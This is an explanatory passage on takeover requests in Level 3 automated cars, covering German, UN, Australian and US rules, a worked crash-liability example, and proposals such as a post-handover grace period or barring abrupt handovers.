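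A German government ethics commission published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017, and several concern handovers. It must be clear at every moment who is responsible for control, and the car should store a record of this. Manufacturers must design the technology so that abrupt emergency handovers are almost never needed, and systems should adapt to how people communicate rather than the reverse. In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help. These rules are not law, but Regulation 157 similarly requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and to stop by itself if necessary.

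According to the National Transport Commission's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System*, Australian ministers have agreed that Level 3 users will have a duty to respond to a takeover request, in addition to the usual rules on licences, alcohol and drugs.

**The United States** had no federal rule on handovers in late 2026. It supported the global technical regulation but, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), can still decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the regulation into law. American safety standards have to be specific and objective, while the regulation depends on the manufacturer's own safety case. NHTSA is instead collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, which may cover the design of controls and displays. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in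 Congress in February 2026, is intended to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

Those state rules differ on who counts as the driver. Florida's 2019 law generally treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even if a person is inside. California's 2012 law gives that role to the person in the driver's seat. It also requires the car to alert the driver if the technology fails, let the driver take over by brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and be able to stop if the driver doesn't. Who pays for injuries depends mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability, as it did in the Benavides case, and neither law settles it.

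### A crash three seconds into a ten-second warning

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway and issues a takeover request because of a lane closure known in advance. The driver is sober and has been reading, which the rules allow. She looks up, sees cones and grabs the wheel after 3 seconds. The system switches off. Two seconds later she hits a car in the next lane, injuring its driver.

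If the car issued the request at the last permitted moment, the closure was about 374 metres away. After 3 seconds she still had 290 metres, or more than 10 seconds at that speed. She had no need to rush, but she could have known that only if the car displayed the distance or a countdown.

The car probably complied with Regulation 157. A driver can end the system's control by turning the wheel firmly, without waiting for the 10 seconds to pass. The regulation allows but does not require the car to suppress steering that would cause a collision. An approval authority could still ask whether the force threshold was too low for someone who had only just looked up. Under the new Regulation 185, the system might have stayed in control until she was suitably engaged, although the drafters want to revise that text because it is unclear about deactivation.

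National law decides who answers for the injuries:

| Place | Who was legally driving at impact | Who probably answers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the Act applies | The driver, from the third second | Her insurer, if she drove carelessly or if the car caused the crash while driving itself |
| Germany | The driver, before and after the request | The insurer of the car's registered keeper, even without fault; the driver too, unless she shows she was not at fault |
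| Florida | The system for 3 seconds, then the driver | The driver if negligent; the manufacturer if the design was defective |
| California | The person in the driver's seat throughout | As in Florida |
| Any of these, in a Level 2 car | The driver throughout | The driver first, and perhaps the manufacturer |

The German victim is best placed, because in Germany the keeper of a car is liable for the harm it causes whether or not anyone drove badly. In Britain, neither the ordinary rules nor the special insurance rules for self-driving cars would clearly cover the victim if a court found that the driver had reacted as a careful person would and that the car did not cause the crash while it was driving itself.

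To convict the driver, a British prosecutor would have to prove that she fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances, which include having had 3 seconds to look up from a book. She would have a reasonable defence. But if she had kept her hands in her lap and the car had hit something in the fifth second, she would not have needed one. This protection encourages drivers to wait, which is sensible when the system is coping but very dangerous when it isn't.

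### A grace period after takeover

One remedy is to protect the driver from blame for a fixed time after a request to take over. The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen have argued for a rule of this kind. In the example, the crash would fall within a 10-second grace period, and the manufacturer would be responsible for it. That seems fair, since the manufacturer invited the driver to look away and chose how to ask her to take over again.

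If the driver's 10 seconds of protection start at the takeover, they also cover every override the system did not request. A driver who wanted to exceed the speed limit could press the accelerator, take control and blame the manufacturer for what happened next. Starting the 10 seconds at the system's takeover request avoids this, but it doesn't protect a driver who steps in because the system has missed a hazard and issued no request.

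Manufacturers could also object that they would be paying for driving they can't control, and might respond by making their cars harder to override. Any fixed period will also be too short or too long for many drivers, because takeover times vary so much.

A presumption would work better than an immunity. For the first 10 seconds after a request to take over, a court could presume that an ordinary mistake, such as a clumsy swerve, resulted from the handover. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing that the driver was drunk, reckless or already fully aware of the road. Either way, the injured person should be able to claim from an insurer immediately, leaving the insurer and the manufacturer to dispute liability between themselves.

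### Barring abrupt handovers

The German ethics commission wanted to make sudden handovers practically unnecessary. Canada and its co-sponsors want to add a similar requirement to Regulation 185. If there is too little time for a safe transition, a car with a fallback user would have to bring itself to a safe state instead of relying on the user.

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects an unexpected lane closure 250 metres ahead. It will reach the closure in about 7 seconds, which is too soon for a 10-second handover. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, so the car has about 2.4 seconds before it must start braking. It can alert the driver in that time, then brake whether or not she has responded. She can still take over if she has understood the situation, but the car can stop in time without her.

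The strongest objection to a ban is that a car that has lost its forward sensors or power steering may be unable to stop safely by itself, and a poor human response could then be better than none. Backup sensors and actuators reduce this problem but cost money. A ban would also mean more cars stopping on motorways, some of them for hazards that a driver could have passed easily.

The accompanying proposal for a gradual transfer has a different weakness, which appears in emergencies. If a driver swerves to avoid a child the sensors missed, a system that releases control slowly, or increases its control again because the driver's steering looks unsafe, resists her when she needs full control immediately. Gradual transfer is therefore much better suited to a handover the system requested than to an unrequested swerve.

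### Dropping the human fallback

The most radical proposal is to stop relying on a person to take over, so that a car either assists a driver who is always responsible or drives without needing one. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took this approach after its test drivers stopped paying attention and one fell asleep. BMW and Mercedes have since withdrawn their Level 3 systems, though for commercial reasons.

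Regulation 157 already requires a Level 3 car to stop by itself when nobody responds. The step to Level 4 is still substantial, because the car would also have to reach a safe state after the severe failures in which a Level 3 car may still depend on its driver. If Level 4 replaced Level 3, buyers would probably wait longer and pay more, and those who now watch films in traffic jams would lose a system that seems to have worked tolerably well at low speeds.

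If Level 3 disappears before affordable Level 4 cars arrive, most drivers will be left with Level 2, which demands more of them. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the automation specialist Frank Mütze objects that a Level 2 driver has to monitor a complex machine for long periods and "then intervene in a split second", yet remains fully responsible in law. Replacing Level 3's 10-second warning with no warning would be unlikely to protect drivers.

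A privately owned Level 4 car would still hand over control sometimes, for instance when it leaves the motorway and its owner wants to drive the last few miles home. But it could wait until she was ready. If she were asleep, it could park at the next services and let her drive on when she woke up.
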